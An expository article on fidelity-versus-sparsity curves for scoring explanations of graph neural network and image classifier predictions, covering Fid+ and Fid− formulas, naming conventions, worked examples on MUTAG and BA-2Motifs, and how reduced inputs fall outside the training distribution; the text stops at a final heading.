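# Fidelity-versus-sparsity curves for scoring explanations, and the problem of inputs outside the training distribution

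## Explaining a prediction and testing the explanation by removal

A fidelity-versus-sparsity curve scores an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction. The explanation ranks the parts of a single input, such as the bonds of a molecule, the pixels of a photograph, or the words of a sentence, by importance. An evaluator removes parts in that order and runs the model on what remains. Fidelity measures how the output changes. Sparsity is one minus the share of the input that the explanation contains, so a small explanation has high sparsity. The curve plots fidelity against sparsity. Researchers use the term mostly for graph neural networks, models whose input is a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges), but similar curves exist for image and language models.

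The method is appealing because it requires only running the model, not knowing the right explanation beforehand. But the model then runs on inputs with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A change in output on such an input doesn't necessarily mean that the missing piece mattered to the original prediction.

### From a prediction to a ranking

MUTAG, a small data set used throughout the literature on graph neural networks, is a convenient example. It contains 188 nitro compounds that chemists tested for mutagenic effects on the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, 125 of them are highly mutagenic and the other 63 are weakly mutagenic or not mutagenic. Each atom is a node and each bond is an edge. The first molecule in the file, which the tutorial *Graph Classification* uses as an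 illustration, has 17 atoms, each with a list of seven numbers, and 19 bonds. The software stores each bond as two edges, one in each direction, so the molecule has 38 edges.

A classifier turns this graph into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. Suppose the logits are 3 for "mutagenic" and 1 for "not mutagenic", which gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.88. If removing a bond lowers both logits by 1, the "mutagenic" logit drops by a third, but the probability and the predicted class stay the same. An evaluator therefore has to specify which output they are studying. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) record the logit, the probability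 and the margin between the chosen class and the rest. They also fix the class in advance as the one the model predicts for the intact graph, so it stays the same even if the prediction changes during the removals.

An explainer assigns each part of the input an importance score for a single prediction. The explanation is the set of highest-scoring parts, up to a chosen size. For a molecule, this set is a subgraph. Most explainers for graph networks score every edge and leave the cut-off to the user (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*).

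The scores can come from different procedures. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how strongly the class score would respond to a tiny change in each input number. GNNExplainer, a standard method for graphs, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge. It adjusts the weights to preserve the prediction, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. For images, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) repeatedly hides random patches of a photograph and scores each pixel by the model's average output across the trials in which that pixel stayed visible. In one example, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, predicted that a photograph of several sheep contained a cow. The pixels that ranked highest for "cow" lay on a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data held few black sheep.

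Explanation methods often rank the parts of an input differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). They argue that every method relies on assumptions about what it means for a part to be absent, or about what to compare the input with. Anyone who wants to act on a ranking needs a way to test it.

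### What an edge does inside a graph neural network

A graph neural network passes information along the edges of its input graph, so removing an edge changes the computation itself, whereas removing a pixel from an image changes only a few input values.

The network works in layers. In each layer every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and combines the total with its own list of numbers, its state. After k layers a node's state depends on everything within k edges of it, as Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, explain. To classify a whole molecule, a final step pools the states of all the atoms into one list of numbers, for instance by averaging, and computes the logits from that list. Di Mauro and colleagues put the main types of network into one formula. With a sum as the way of combining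 messages, it reads:

new state of v = φ( h(v), Σ c(u,v) · ψ( h(u), h(v) ) )

Here h(v) is the current state of node v, the sum runs over its neighbours u, ψ computes the message from u to v, and φ computes the update. Three common types differ in the coefficient c(u,v), which is the weight on each message.

In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), every coefficient is 1, so each node simply adds up its messages. A graph convolutional network (GCN) divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges plus one for a loop to itself. If a carbon atom with three bonds is bonded to an atom with two, their degrees are 4 and 3, and the coefficient is 1/√12, or about 0.29. Removing one of the carbon's other bonds raises the coefficient on this one to 1/√9, or about 0.33. A graph attention network (GAT, with a later version called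 GATv2) computes a learned score for each neighbour and applies the softmax, so that the weights around a node add up to 1. If one neighbour is removed, the weights of the others increase to keep the total at 1.

An edge in a GCN or GAT thus carries a message and helps set the weights of messages on other edges, whereas an edge in a GIN only carries a message.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the shortage of right answers

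*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by humans can produce convincing reasons for a classifier's decisions, with no guarantee that those reasons have any relation to the classifier. The paper warns that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

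Judging explanations by eye can go wrong. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compares heatmaps, which are images coloured by importance score, for a handwritten "3". One heatmap highlights the whole digit, which looks sensible but doesn't help explain why the classifier answered "3" rather than "8". Another marks the horizontal bar and the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. That empty space is part of the evidence, but a person outlining the object would not include it. Petsiuk and colleagues similarly criticise scoring explanations against boxes that people have drawn around objects. If a model recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explainer that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score.

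Explanations are harder to judge by intuition for graphs than for images. Most people can tell whether a heatmap highlights the sheep in a photo, but few can look at a molecule and tell which atoms make it toxic.

An alternative is to compare explanations with known right answers, but these are scarce. For realistic image and text tasks, they depend on human judgment, which Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* as subjective, expensive and slow to collect. Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people would not need to explain the model if they already knew how it reasons. A human-defined answer is a guess about the model, usually based on knowledge of the subject matter.

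Chemistry shows how shaky the guess can be. Luo and colleagues, who built an explainer called PGExplainer, took the nitro group (NO₂) and the amino group (NH₂) to be the true causes of mutagenicity, and filtered out mutagens that had neither. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) disputes the amino group, on the ground that it needs activation by enzymes which the original tests left out, and settles on a nitro group attached to a benzene ring as the only telling structure. But in the collection of 4,337 molecules which that paper uses, only 448 of the 2,401 mutagens contain it. A model that classifies the other 1,953 correctly must be using something else. The paper deals with this by keeping just the 2,301 molecules whose label agrees with the rule. (The chemical argument also comes from the 1991 publication behind the 188-compound MUTAG set, so it may not carry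 over to the larger collection.)

Researchers can get firmer answers by inventing the task. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues label molecules by a logical rule, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and balance the data so that each combination of present and absent groups is equally common. The rule determines which atoms a correct explanation should pick out, but a model can in principle reach the right labels in another way. High accuracy on balanced data makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Synthetic tasks are good for checking methods, but they do not help someone judge a doubtful ranking for a model of real molecules.

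### Two questions for a removal test

Removal tests aim to measure faithfulness and don't require a ground-truth explanation. To test whether the explanation is necessary, the evaluator removes it from the input and checks whether the model's output changes. To test whether it is sufficient, the evaluator keeps only the explanation and checks whether the output stays the same. The graph literature calls the necessity score Fid+ and the sufficiency score Fid−.

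The answers can differ for good reasons. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and the model needs only one to predict "mutagenic". Either group is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other remains if one is removed. If the model needs both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

Explainers also tend to do better on one question than the other. On the 2,301 molecules just described, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* compares GNNExplainer with CF-GNNExplainer, a variant that looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction. Removing CF-GNNExplainer's explanations changed the predicted class in 96% of cases, but keeping only those explanations preserved it in just 7%. For GNNExplainer, the figures were 72% and 97%. Size accounts for some of this difference, because CF-GNNExplainer's explanations averaged about 8 edges and GNNExplainer's had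 15. A larger subgraph is more likely to preserve the prediction on its own, so a score is hard to interpret without the explanation's size.

Answering both questions requires inputs that nobody collected. The training distribution is the probability distribution that a model's training examples come from, and nobody knows it exactly. An out-of-distribution input is one that would be very unlikely under that distribution. A new input can still be ordinary, as another nitro compound of the same general kind would be for a MUTAG model. According to *A Structural Feature-Based Approach for Comprehensive Graph Classification* (2024), the molecules in MUTAG average about 18 atoms and 20 bonds, the smallest has 10 of each, and the largest has 28 atoms and 33 bonds. If an evaluator keeps only a five-bond explanation of the 17-atom molecule, the result has half as many bonds as the smallest molecule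 in the data. Removing the same five bonds leaves 14, which is within the usual range, though what remains may make no chemical sense. A poor score may then reflect the model's trouble with unfamiliar graphs rather than a poor explanation, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) cautions.

Removal tests were used on images before they were applied to graphs. In 2015 Samek and colleagues used heatmaps to rank image regions by relevance, then overwrote the regions with random values, most relevant first, in blocks of nine by nine pixels. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and scored each ranking by the average fall in the classifier's output over those steps. In 2018 Petsiuk and colleagues introduced paired deletion and insertion curves, which track the class probability as important pixels are removed from an image and as they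 are added to a blurred copy of it. In 2019 Pope, Kolouri and colleagues applied a removal test to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They blanked out every node with an importance above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, called the resulting loss of accuracy "fidelity", and reported sparsity as a separate number. Methods were hard to compare this way because their sparsity differed. On graphs of objects in country and city scenes, a gradient method had a fidelity of 0.40 at a sparsity of 12%, and another method had 0.07 at 59%, so the gradient method may have scored higher largely because it blanked out more of the graph. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced the explainer SubgraphX, addressed the problem by plotting fidelity against sparsity and comparing methods only at similar levels of sparsity.

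## How a fidelity-versus-sparsity curve is built

Each point on the curve comes from running one trained model on a set of test graphs, first intact and then with parts missing. For every graph, the evaluator fixes a target class, ranks the edges, removes the top-ranked edges up to a chosen size or keeps only those, and runs the model again. The point's height is the average change in output. Repeating this at other sizes gives the rest of the curve, and the area under the curve summarizes it as a single score.

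### From a ranking to a point

The recorded output is usually the probability of the class the model predicts for the intact graph, but other outputs work too. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies the method to models that locate objects in a picture, using as the output a similarity score between the original detection and what the model detects in the altered image.

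The evaluator then needs every explainer to rank the same kind of unit, but some score nodes and others score edges. In *FlowX*, Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared their explainer with ten others by converting every explanation to edge scores. Explainers that score nodes did relatively badly on one task, which Gui and colleagues attributed to information lost in the conversion. The unit also affects the sparsity figure. If a molecule has 17 atoms and 19 bonds, and the explanation is a nitro group with 3 atoms and 2 bonds, its sparsity is 0.82 counted in atoms and 0.89 in bonds.

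*PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark on power grids, lists three ways to select edges from a ranking: fix the sparsity, keep every edge above a score threshold, or keep the k best edges. With a threshold, the size of the explanation depends on how the explainer spreads its scores. For this reason, when *Zorro* (2021) tried the fixed threshold that Pope and colleagues used, sparsity varied more than under the other rules.

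Most curves therefore use fixed sparsity levels, though small graphs can't match them exactly. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used eight levels from 0.50 to 0.85, and its explainer rounds the number of nodes down. In a 17-atom molecule, a sparsity of 0.65 allows 5.95 atoms and 0.70 allows 5.1, so both levels produce the same five atoms, with an actual sparsity of 0.71. Plotting the actual sparsity is safer than plotting the requested level.

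The model then runs on two reduced graphs, one without the explanation and one with only the explanation. Removing an edge can mean deleting it or overwriting its values, and the choice affects the result. At a sparsity of 0.7, the graph without the explanation keeps 70% of its edges, and the explanation alone has the other 30%. With eight sparsity levels and 200 test graphs, the two curves take 3,400 runs of the model, including one for each intact graph. Some explainers use random steps in training and give a different ranking each time, so Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024) averaged the curves in *GOAt* over ten runs.

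### The formulas

Let G be the intact graph, S the explanation, G∖S the graph without the explanation, and |S| and |G| the numbers of edges. Let f be the model's probability for the target class. For one graph:

sparsity = 1 − |S| / |G|

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G∖S)

Fid− = f(G) − f(S)

The reported scores are averages over all test graphs. A good explanation has a high Fid+, because removing it makes the prediction worse, and a low Fid−, because keeping only the explanation largely preserves the prediction.

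The accuracy versions replace the probability with a 1 if the model gives the right class and a 0 if it doesn't:

Fid+ (accuracy) = [1 if the class for G is right] − [1 if the class for G∖S is right]

Fid− (accuracy) = [1 if the class for G is right] − [1 if the class for S is right]

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey*, give both an accuracy version and a probability version of fidelity, and note that the probability version is more sensitive. In a task with two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 is large but doesn't change accuracy.

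A prediction can count as "right" if it matches the true label or if it matches the model's own original prediction. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, offers both options in its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. When the function uses the true label, it also takes the absolute value of each difference. Suppose that removing the explanation makes the model wrong on one graph and corrects its mistake on another. The differences are +1 and −1, which average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1. With only two classes, the library's two options always agree, because any change of class also changes whether the answer is correct. With more classes, a switch from one wrong class to another counts only in the comparison with the model's original prediction.

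Names and signs also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call their version of Fid− "Inv-Fidelity", while Li and colleagues use "inverse fidelity" for a difference with the opposite sign. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark for graph explanations, uses "sparsity" for the entropy of the importance scores, which measures how evenly an explainer spreads its scores over the graph. If 25 nodes have equal scores, the entropy is log 25, or about 3.2, and if one node has all of the score, it is 0. Dai and colleagues use "Fidelity+" for a test that adds features and "Fidelity−" for one that removes edges, which is roughly the reverse of the usual naming.

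| Term | Source | Meaning | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Fidelity | Zhang and colleagues | probability for G minus probability for S | lower |
| Inverse fidelity | Li and colleagues | accuracy on S minus accuracy on G | higher |
| Fidelity+ | Dai and colleagues | output as top-ranked features go into an empty input | faster rise |
| Fidelity− | Dai and colleagues | output as edges come out in order of importance | faster fall |
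| Sparsity | *BAGEL* | entropy of the scores | lower |

Misreading the sign of an inverse fidelity score can reverse a result. Li and colleagues report an inverse fidelity of −0.27 for GNNExplainer on a network of scientific papers, meaning accuracy fell by 27 percentage points when the model saw only the explanation. Zhang and colleagues report an Inv-Fidelity of −0.234 for one molecule, meaning the model became more confident.

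### Deletion and insertion

Image researchers describe the same tests by the order of removal. Removing the most relevant pixels first gives the deletion curve, and Fid+ at any size is the original output minus the height of that curve. Removing the least relevant pixels first leaves the highest-ranked pixels in place, which gives the inputs for Fid−. The insertion curve uses these inputs in reverse order, from an empty image to the full one. The inputs match exactly only if both tests fill in the removed pixels the same way. In the original version by Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, but insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

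Curves for images usually show the fraction of pixels removed or inserted on the horizontal axis, whereas papers on graph data tend to use sparsity. A Fid+ curve generally rises with the fraction removed and falls with sparsity, because the explanation shrinks as sparsity increases.

Deletion and insertion can also suit different explainers. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a sharply focused heatmap does better on deletion, where the output should drop as soon as possible, while a more spread-out one does better on insertion because it adds secondary evidence that helps the model recognise a still mostly blank image. The paper uses this to explain why its own method led on deletion while Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE did well on insertion.

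### A ten-edge example

Suppose a graph has ten edges and the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90. Two explainers rank the edges differently, and the evaluator removes up to five edges following each ranking.

| Edges removed | Sparsity | Output, ranking A | Fid+, ranking A | Output, ranking B | Fid+, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
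| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At a sparsity of 0.5, rankings A and B both have a Fid+ of 0.60. Their top five edges may be the same in a different order, in which case the reduced graphs are identical and no test at that size could distinguish the rankings. At a sparsity of 0.8, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.10. If the task has two classes, the predicted class changes after two removals under A and after four under B.

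The area under the Fid+ curve takes the order into account. Joining the points with straight lines makes each step a strip 0.1 wide, whose area is 0.1 times the average of its two heights. Over removal fractions from 0 to 0.5, the strips for A add up to:

0.1 × (0/2 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.60/2) = 0.215

The same sum for B is 0.105. Dividing each sum by the width of the range gives an average Fid+ of 0.43 for A and 0.21 for B.

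The scores depend on the range over which the area is computed. If the evaluator stopped at three edges, the areas would be 0.0975 and 0.0225, and A's score would be more than four times B's instead of about twice. If they continued to ten edges, both curves would end at the same empty graph, and much of the area would come from explanations too large to be useful. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from Petsiuk and colleagues in which covering about 4% of an image's pixels changed the class a model predicted. An area over the full range gives little weight to such an early drop.

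Papers also differ in which area they measure. Samek and colleagues measured the area above the output curve, where higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues measured the area below it, where lower is better for deletion. In the ten-edge example, the areas below the output curves are 0.235 for A and 0.345 for B. For each ranking, the areas above and below add up to 0.45, the original output times the width of the range, so A scores better under both conventions.

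### Combining the two curves

Fid+ and Fid− can disagree about which explainer is best. Yuan and colleagues tested several explainers on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain either a house-shaped group of five nodes or a ring of five. At a sparsity of 0.7, PGExplainer had a Fid+ of 0.11, far below the 0.49 of a random ranking. But it had the best Fid− of any method, at 0.02, against 0.54 for the random ranking.

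Sometimes the disagreement comes from how the explainer was trained. Gui and colleagues trained one version of FlowX to find necessary edges and another to find sufficient ones, and each generally did best on the curve for the property it was trained to find. The main exception was Fid− on Graph-SST2, a set of sentences represented as word graphs, where a rival method that builds its explanations up from nothing did better. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two words are enough to reveal a sentence's sentiment, but that many must be removed before the prediction changes. RCExplainer was introduced in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021). Lu and colleagues similarly attribute its high Fid+ to a design that aims for a large drop when the explanation is removed.

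Some researchers merge both scores into one number. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so an explanation scores well only if both parts are high. With a Fid+ of 0.3, the score is 0.46 if Fid− is 0 and 0.30 if Fid− is 0.7.

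According to its documentation, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity_curve_auc* computes the area under Fid+ / (1 − Fid−), not the area under Fid+ that its name suggests. This ratio increases as Fid− gets worse. With a Fid+ of 0.3, it is 0.3 if the explanation fully preserves the prediction (Fid− = 0) and 1.0 if Fid− is 0.7. Readers who find a "fidelity AUC" in a paper should check which formula produced it.

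Zhang and colleagues use another harmonic mean, which also adjusts for sparsity, and report each explainer's best result across their eight sparsity levels. Reporting only the best result leaves out how well an explainer does at other sizes, and it can mean comparing one explainer's small explanations with another's large ones.

### Why size matters

Even if every reduced graph looked like training data, the scores would still depend on the size of the explanation. An explanation that includes the whole graph has a Fid− of exactly 0, because keeping everything changes nothing. Its Fid+ is the difference between the original output and the output for an empty graph, which is usually large. (Lu and colleagues show that a GCN produces an output even if every edge and node feature is zero, because its layers add constants.) As *BAGEL* points out, the complete input determines the model's behaviour,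 so an explanation that repeats it is faithful but useless.

In less extreme cases too, larger explanations generally improve both scores, as Zhang and colleagues note. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods only at the same sparsity, and their random rankings show how much of a score can come from size alone. At a sparsity of 0.7, removing a random 30% of the edges gives a Fid+ of 0.49 on BA-2Motifs but only 0.09 on Graph-SST2. GNNExplainer scored 0.50 and 0.10 on the same data, hardly better than the random rankings.

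Fid− can also fall below 0. In the molecule with an Inv-Fidelity of −0.234, Zhang and colleagues' explainer had selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. The complete nitro groups scored −0.143. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oxygen alone is enough for the network to identify a mutagen. But if the probability rises when other atoms are removed, those atoms may have been evidence against the class, and so part of how the model reached its original output. The signed formula gives an explanation a better score for leaving out such evidence.

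Li and colleagues propose a measure that treats changes in either direction as errors:

explanation confidence = 1 − |f(G) − f(S)| / f(G)

If the original probability is 0.6, an explanation that gives 0.8 and one that gives 0.4 both score 0.67. (Li and colleagues say that the measure always lies between 0 and 1. With several classes it can be negative: a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 scores −1.)

They also designed it to deal with the fact that the same sparsity means different things for different graphs. Halving a large neighbourhood may leave plenty of evidence for a prediction, while halving a small one may destroy it. In MUTAG, a sparsity of 0.8 allows 2 bonds in the smallest molecule and 6 in the largest. Two bonds are just enough for one nitro group. If the small molecule has two such groups, a correct explanation can't fit, and if the large one has a single group, the explanation has to include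 four irrelevant bonds. Fixing the number of edges instead makes the sparsity vary, since five bonds are half of the smallest molecule and 15% of the largest. *Zorro* warns that varying graph sizes can bias an evaluation in this way.

Li and colleagues solve this by swapping the axes. They fix the explanation confidence at each of ten levels from 0.50 to 0.95, find the highest sparsity at which each explanation reaches that level, and average these sparsities. This lets the size of the explanation vary from graph to graph. On three networks of scientific papers, an explainer called GraphMask needed the fewest edges, especially at high confidence. The method measures only sufficiency, so it would replace the Fid− curve but not the Fid+ curve.

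### Missing rankings, ties and empty tails

Some explainers return a set of nodes or edges without ranking them. SubgraphX, for example, searches for one connected subgraph. To draw a curve, an evaluator has to run it again for each subgraph size, and the best five-node subgraph may not contain the best four-node one. The points therefore come from separate explanations rather than from different cutoffs in one ranking.

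Requiring a connected subgraph also takes up space, because the subgraph must include the nodes that link its important parts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a sentence with negative sentiment, SubgraphX would have needed at least three more words to reach the telling word "lameness". In the molecule described above, it could cover only one nitro group. Its curve therefore depends on how far apart the important parts are, as well as on how well it identifies them.

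Other explainers rank only part of the graph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) observes that some give weight to almost every edge while others keep their explanations sparse. Suppose an explainer gives three of ten edges a positive score and the other seven a score of zero. Its top three are meaningful, but an explanation at a sparsity of 0.5 needs two more edges, and there are 21 ways to pick two from seven. The software will still order the tied edges, often as the data file lists them. Renumbering the atoms could then change the fidelity score even though the model and the explainer are the same. Ties among high-scoring edges cause the same problem for smaller explanations.

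*GInX-Eval* deals with this by comparing explainers only at sizes where all of them still provide information. It finds the size at which each explainer stops providing information and uses the smallest as the limit for all of them, but one very sparse explainer can then restrict the comparison to a few edges. Alternatively, the evaluator can break ties at random many times and report the average and the spread, which at least shows where the order of the edges becomes random.

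### A tight mask and a bloated one

Even a complete ranking doesn't determine how large the explanation should be. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two heatmaps for the same image from a synthetic data set of handwritten digits. The model predicted the correct class from either heatmap's highlighted pixels. One heatmap highlighted about 25% of the image and the other about 89%, including areas that the model clearly didn't use. Both had an insertion score of 0.889, a deletion score of 0.164 and a Fid+ of 0.876. The larger heatmap scored slightly better on Fid−, at 0.011 against 0.018.

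A likely reason is that these curves depend mostly on the order of the pixels. If both heatmaps put the important strokes first, the output changes at the same points, and it makes little difference how much else the bloated one highlights further down. The curve tests every cut-off but doesn't score the one that a user would see. (Finding the right size from the shape of a curve is a separate problem.)

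Singh and colleagues penalize size by combining several differences in accuracy between showing and hiding the highlighted pixels, then subtracting the share of the image that is highlighted. The tight heatmap scores 0.864 − 0.247 = 0.617, and the bloated one scores 0.868 − 0.887 = −0.019. The penalty separates the two clearly, but its weight is arbitrary. Highlighting an extra 1% of the image lowers the score as much as losing one percentage point on the accuracy part. The score also depends on the threshold above which a pixel counts as highlighted, and Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest final score.

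## Why a reduced input can fall outside the training distribution

If an evaluator keeps only the nitro group of a molecule, the classifier receives three atoms and two bonds. The smallest molecule in MUTAG has ten atoms and ten bonds, so the model never saw a graph this small in training. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) use this case to argue that fidelity scores violate a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model's inputs in use come from the same distribution as its training data.

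They also looked for the shift directly in BA-2Motifs. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and used it to plot each graph as a point on a plane. The isolated houses and rings landed away from the intact graphs, and so did the graphs left after removing them. This shows that reduced graphs differ from intact ones, but not how a classifier responds to the difference.

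### What training leaves open

Training reduces a model's average error, which weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. Zheng and colleagues describe a good classifier as one whose output is close, on average, to the true probability of each class for a given graph. This guarantees little about any rare graph. If the distance between the output and the true probability runs from 0 to 1, a graph that occurs once in a million adds at most a millionth to the average, however wrong the model is about it. A lone nitro group adds nothing, because it never occurs in the training distribution. The model still gives an output for it, but one that depends on how the network happens to extend the patterns it learned.

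An invented pair of classifiers for BA-2Motifs shows what can go wrong. The house or ring in each graph is attached to a random part of 20 nodes. A graph with a house has at least 25 edges, six in the house and 19 or more in the random part. Suppose one classifier answers "house" whenever the graph contains a house, and another does so only if the graph also has at least 20 edges. Both are right about every graph in the data set, so no training example can tell them apart. (Zheng and colleagues analyse a classifier of this kind.)

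Suppose a graph with 26 edges contains a house, and the outputs are 0 or 1. If the evaluator keeps only the house, the first classifier still predicts "house", but the one with the edge rule switches to "ring". The correct explanation therefore has a perfect Fid− of 0 for the first classifier and the worst possible value, 1, for the other. If the evaluator instead removes ten edges outside the house, 16 remain, and only the classifier with the edge rule changes its prediction. For that classifier, a useless explanation gets a Fid+ of 1.

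### Opposite ends of the sparsity axis

The inputs used to compute Fid− and Fid+ fall outside the training distribution at different explanation sizes. The table shows how many bonds the model receives as input when the full molecule has 19, like the first one in MUTAG.

| Bonds in the explanation | Sparsity | Bonds in the graph for Fid− | Bonds in the graph for Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 2 | 17 |
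| 5 | 0.74 | 5 | 14 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 10 | 9 |
| 14 | 0.26 | 14 | 5 |
| 17 | 0.11 | 17 | 2 |

Fid− uses the model's output on the explanation alone, which at high sparsity is much smaller than the graphs the model was trained on. Fid+ uses the output on what remains after the explanation is removed, so it has the same problem at low sparsity, when little remains. With 19 bonds to divide, one of the two graphs in every row has at most nine, which makes it smaller than any molecule in the data. Most published curves cover sparsities of 0.5 and above, where size is mainly a problem for Fid−.

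Removing only a few edges can still push a graph outside the training distribution. At high sparsity, Fid+ removes little, so its inputs are closer in size to the training graphs, but cutting the two bonds inside a nitro group leaves two oxygen atoms attached to nothing.

### A useless explanation that beats the accepted one

Zheng and colleagues found errors in both directions for one molecule from the larger collection of 4,337 molecules, which they also call MUTAG. They compared the accepted explanation with one that differed from it by ten edges and contained no information about the class.

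| Explanation | Fid+ (higher is better) | Fid− (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.619 | 0.627 |
| Uninformative | 0.697 | −0.030 |

The uninformative explanation scores better on both measures. The accepted one scores poorly on Fid− because the model loses most of its confidence when given only those few edges.

This is one hand-picked molecule, and the accepted answer comes from the disputed chemical rule about nitro and amino groups. The model, a GCN, classified 81% of the test molecules correctly and may have used something other than that rule. Zheng and colleagues' second example avoids part of this difficulty, because in BA-2Motifs the house or ring defines the class and the GCN was right on 99% of test graphs. In one such graph, removing the true explanation slightly raised the probability (Fid+ of −0.012), while an uninformative explanation had a Fid+ of −0.010. This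 may be because the reduced inputs were unfamiliar, or because the model predicts "ring" whenever it finds no house. In the second case, removing a ring would change nothing even on graphs from the training distribution.

Images show a similar effect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes cases in which removing random pixels changes the classification more than removing pixels in an orderly way. It attributes this to the pattern that scattered holes form, which can add misleading information to the image.

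### Splitting the score in two

A little algebra separates the two effects. Let x be the input, S the removed part, and f the model's output for the target class. Let g be the average of f over all real inputs that share the unremoved part of x. Adding and subtracting g gives:

Fid+ = f(x) − f(x without S) = [f(x) − g] + [g − f(x without S)]

The first bracket is the information lost, which is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over real inputs that share the unremoved part. The second bracket is the gap between that average and the model's output on the reduced input, caused by the input being artificial.

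Suppose f(x) is 0.90, g is 0.80 and the output without S is 0.30. Fid+ is 0.60, but only 0.10 of that is lost information, and the other 0.50 comes from the artificial input. The effect of the artificial input can also be negative. If f(x) is still 0.90 but g is 0.40 and the output without S is 0.85, an informative part looks unimportant because the loss of 0.50 and the gap of −0.45 nearly cancel, leaving a Fid+ of 0.05.

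Fid− splits the same way, with g averaged over real inputs that contain the explanation. For the accepted explanation in Zheng and colleagues' molecule, an evaluator could average the model's output over all molecules with the same group. If that average were high, most of the 0.627 would come from giving the model the group in isolation. If it were low, the evaluator could conclude that the group isn't enough to produce a high output.

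The average is harder to obtain for Fid+. A set of 188 molecules may contain no second molecule with the same remainder, so the evaluator would need a separate model to fill in the removed part realistically. Any error in that model would carry over into g.

### The copied feature

A simple example shows why we can't treat the first bracket as the model's real reliance on S and the second as an artefact.

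Suppose a model receives readings from two thermometers, each 1 for hot and 0 for cold. The thermometers always agree, and half of all days are hot. The model outputs the reading of thermometer 1 and ignores thermometer 2. On a hot day, the evaluator removes one reading by setting it to 0:

| Removed | Output before | Output after | g | First bracket | Second bracket | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
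| Thermometer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When thermometer 1 is missing, thermometer 2 still reads "hot". Every real day with that reading has an output of 1, so g is 1 and no information is lost, even though the model uses thermometer 1. The ordinary Fid+ correctly reflects this use, but it relies on an input that never occurs, with one thermometer hot and the other cold.

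The sufficiency test has the opposite problem. If the evaluator keeps only thermometer 2 and averages over real hot days, the output is again 1, so a reading the model ignores looks like a complete explanation.

The last row shows that the second bracket also depends on more than whether the input is unfamiliar. Two cold readings describe an ordinary cold day, but the bracket is still 0.5 because the evaluator put in "cold" instead of averaging over hot and cold days.

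### True to the model or true to the data

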